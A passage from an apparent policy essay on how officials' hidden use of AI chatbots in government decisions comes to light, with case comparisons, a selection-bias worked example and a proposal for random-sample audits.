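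AI use is much harder to detect when an agency uses it to choose which regulations to repeal, because the choice comes before the agency publishes anything. Agencies treat documents from this stage as internal deliberation, as the housing department did when it withheld its prompts. An agency could ask a chatbot one question about a thousand regulations, much as Fox did with the grants. If it then published a well-argued proposal to repeal 50 of them, the public would not learn what it had asked.

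Agencies can reply that they have always taken suggestions from lobbyists, think tanks and junior staff without publishing each one. A repeal has to be justified by the reasons the agency gives, and those reasons are no worse because a chatbot found them. This is a strong defence of any single repeal but a weaker one of the whole selection, because a badly worded question can bias the entire list even when every proposal on it looks reasonable. Publishing the question and the full list of answers would reveal that bias, and would take little work if the agency had saved them.

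### Auditors who use AI themselves

Auditors have better access than reporters and do not need a scandal or a lawsuit to start work. They are also starting to use AI themselves. Graham (2026), in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*, reports that the inspector general for the US Department of Veterans Affairs uses Copilot Chat to review material from inspections of medical facilities, including interview transcripts, questionnaire responses and notes of what inspectors saw.

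The office uses Copilot openly, so its AI use is not hidden, but a summary could still leave out something important, as in the housing file. A hospital's managers would challenge a false criticism in the report, but they have little reason to complain if a criticism has been left out.

Auditors should find this easier to fix than most officials do, because they already keep working papers that let a colleague trace each finding back to the evidence. Adding the prompt and the output to those papers would be a small change. A second inspector could also check the summaries for a few facilities against the full transcripts. An office that did this with its own reports would be much better placed to ask a hospital or a housing department to do the same.

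### How the cases came to light

The police and Kingsland rows in the table count from the briefing and the vote, and the grants row from the terminations.

| Case | Who asked | What officials told them | What settled it | Time until the AI use became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Midlands Police | MPs | "We do not use AI" | The chief constable's letter | Under three months |
| Humanities grants | Grantees, then three associations in court | DOGE had cancelled the awards | Spreadsheets and testimony | 11 months |
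| Kingsland | A reporter | The city manager handed over everything | 1,974 ChatGPT sessions | Eight and a half months |

Formal power explains the differences poorly. The MPs could question a chief constable in public but got a wrong answer. The reporter had only a records law, which had not worked for him with most other governments, but he got nearly three years of chats because one official decided to cooperate. The lawsuit was the most dependable method because it did not rely on anyone's memory or goodwill, but it was also the slowest and surely the most expensive.

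In each case, something unusual had to happen before outsiders learned about the AI. The police cited a match that had never taken place. DOGE cancelled so many grants that national organisations went to court. Spell chose to export his whole account. Smaller cases also came to light in unusual ways, such as through a refusal letter that wrongly said Kémy Adé's job was building robot panels. *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* (Jeantet and Savarese, 2023) reports that the people of Porto Alegre learned ChatGPT had written a law on stolen water meters because the councillor who proposed it announced it after the vote.

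Known cases are therefore a poor sample of AI use in government. Suppose officials use AI in 10,000 decisions, and 500 of those decisions contain an error that outsiders could spot. Suppose also that outsiders discover the AI use in 20% of the decisions with such an error, but in only 0.2% of the rest.

| | Visible error | No visible error |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions made with AI | 500 | 9,500 |
| Share in which the AI use becomes public | 20% | 0.2% |
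| Known cases | 100 | 19 |

A journalist who collected all 119 known cases would find a visible error in 84% of them, although the true rate is 5%, and might wrongly conclude that officials' AI drafts nearly always contain errors. Her collection would be useful for showing that such errors happen and how people miss them, but it could not show how common they are.

The number of known cases can also fall even if officials use AI as often as before. If better models reduced the visible errors from 500 to 100, the known cases would drop from 119 to about 40. The summaries might still omit medical letters at the old rate, because the 500 included only errors that outsiders can see.

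Scandals alone don't show how often hidden AI use does harm or good. An AI summary that leaves out a consultant's letter causes no scandal, and neither does one that saves a family's claim by putting the letter in its first line. People on both sides of the argument over tracking overlook this. Those who want more tracking sometimes treat each scandal as a sign of many more hidden problems, and those who would rely on sign-off can point to how few scandals there are among millions of decisions.

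Spell's export partly avoids the problem because it covers his routine requests as well as his embarrassing ones. A researcher could draw 100 of the 1,974 sessions at random, trace each into the city's documents and count the errors that remained. The result would apply only to Spell, and officials who volunteer their full history may be more careful than those who refuse, or just less worried about disclosure. It would still be better evidence about ordinary use than any number of conspicuous errors, such as invented football matches.

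An auditor could check a whole council by comparing a random sample of decisions with their full files, instead of waiting for complaints. If she checked 200 AI-assisted refusals and found no serious errors, she could be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors was below about 1.5% (three divided by 200). To choose the 200, she would need a list of the refusals in which officers had used AI. Without one, she would have to sample from all refusals and read far more files.
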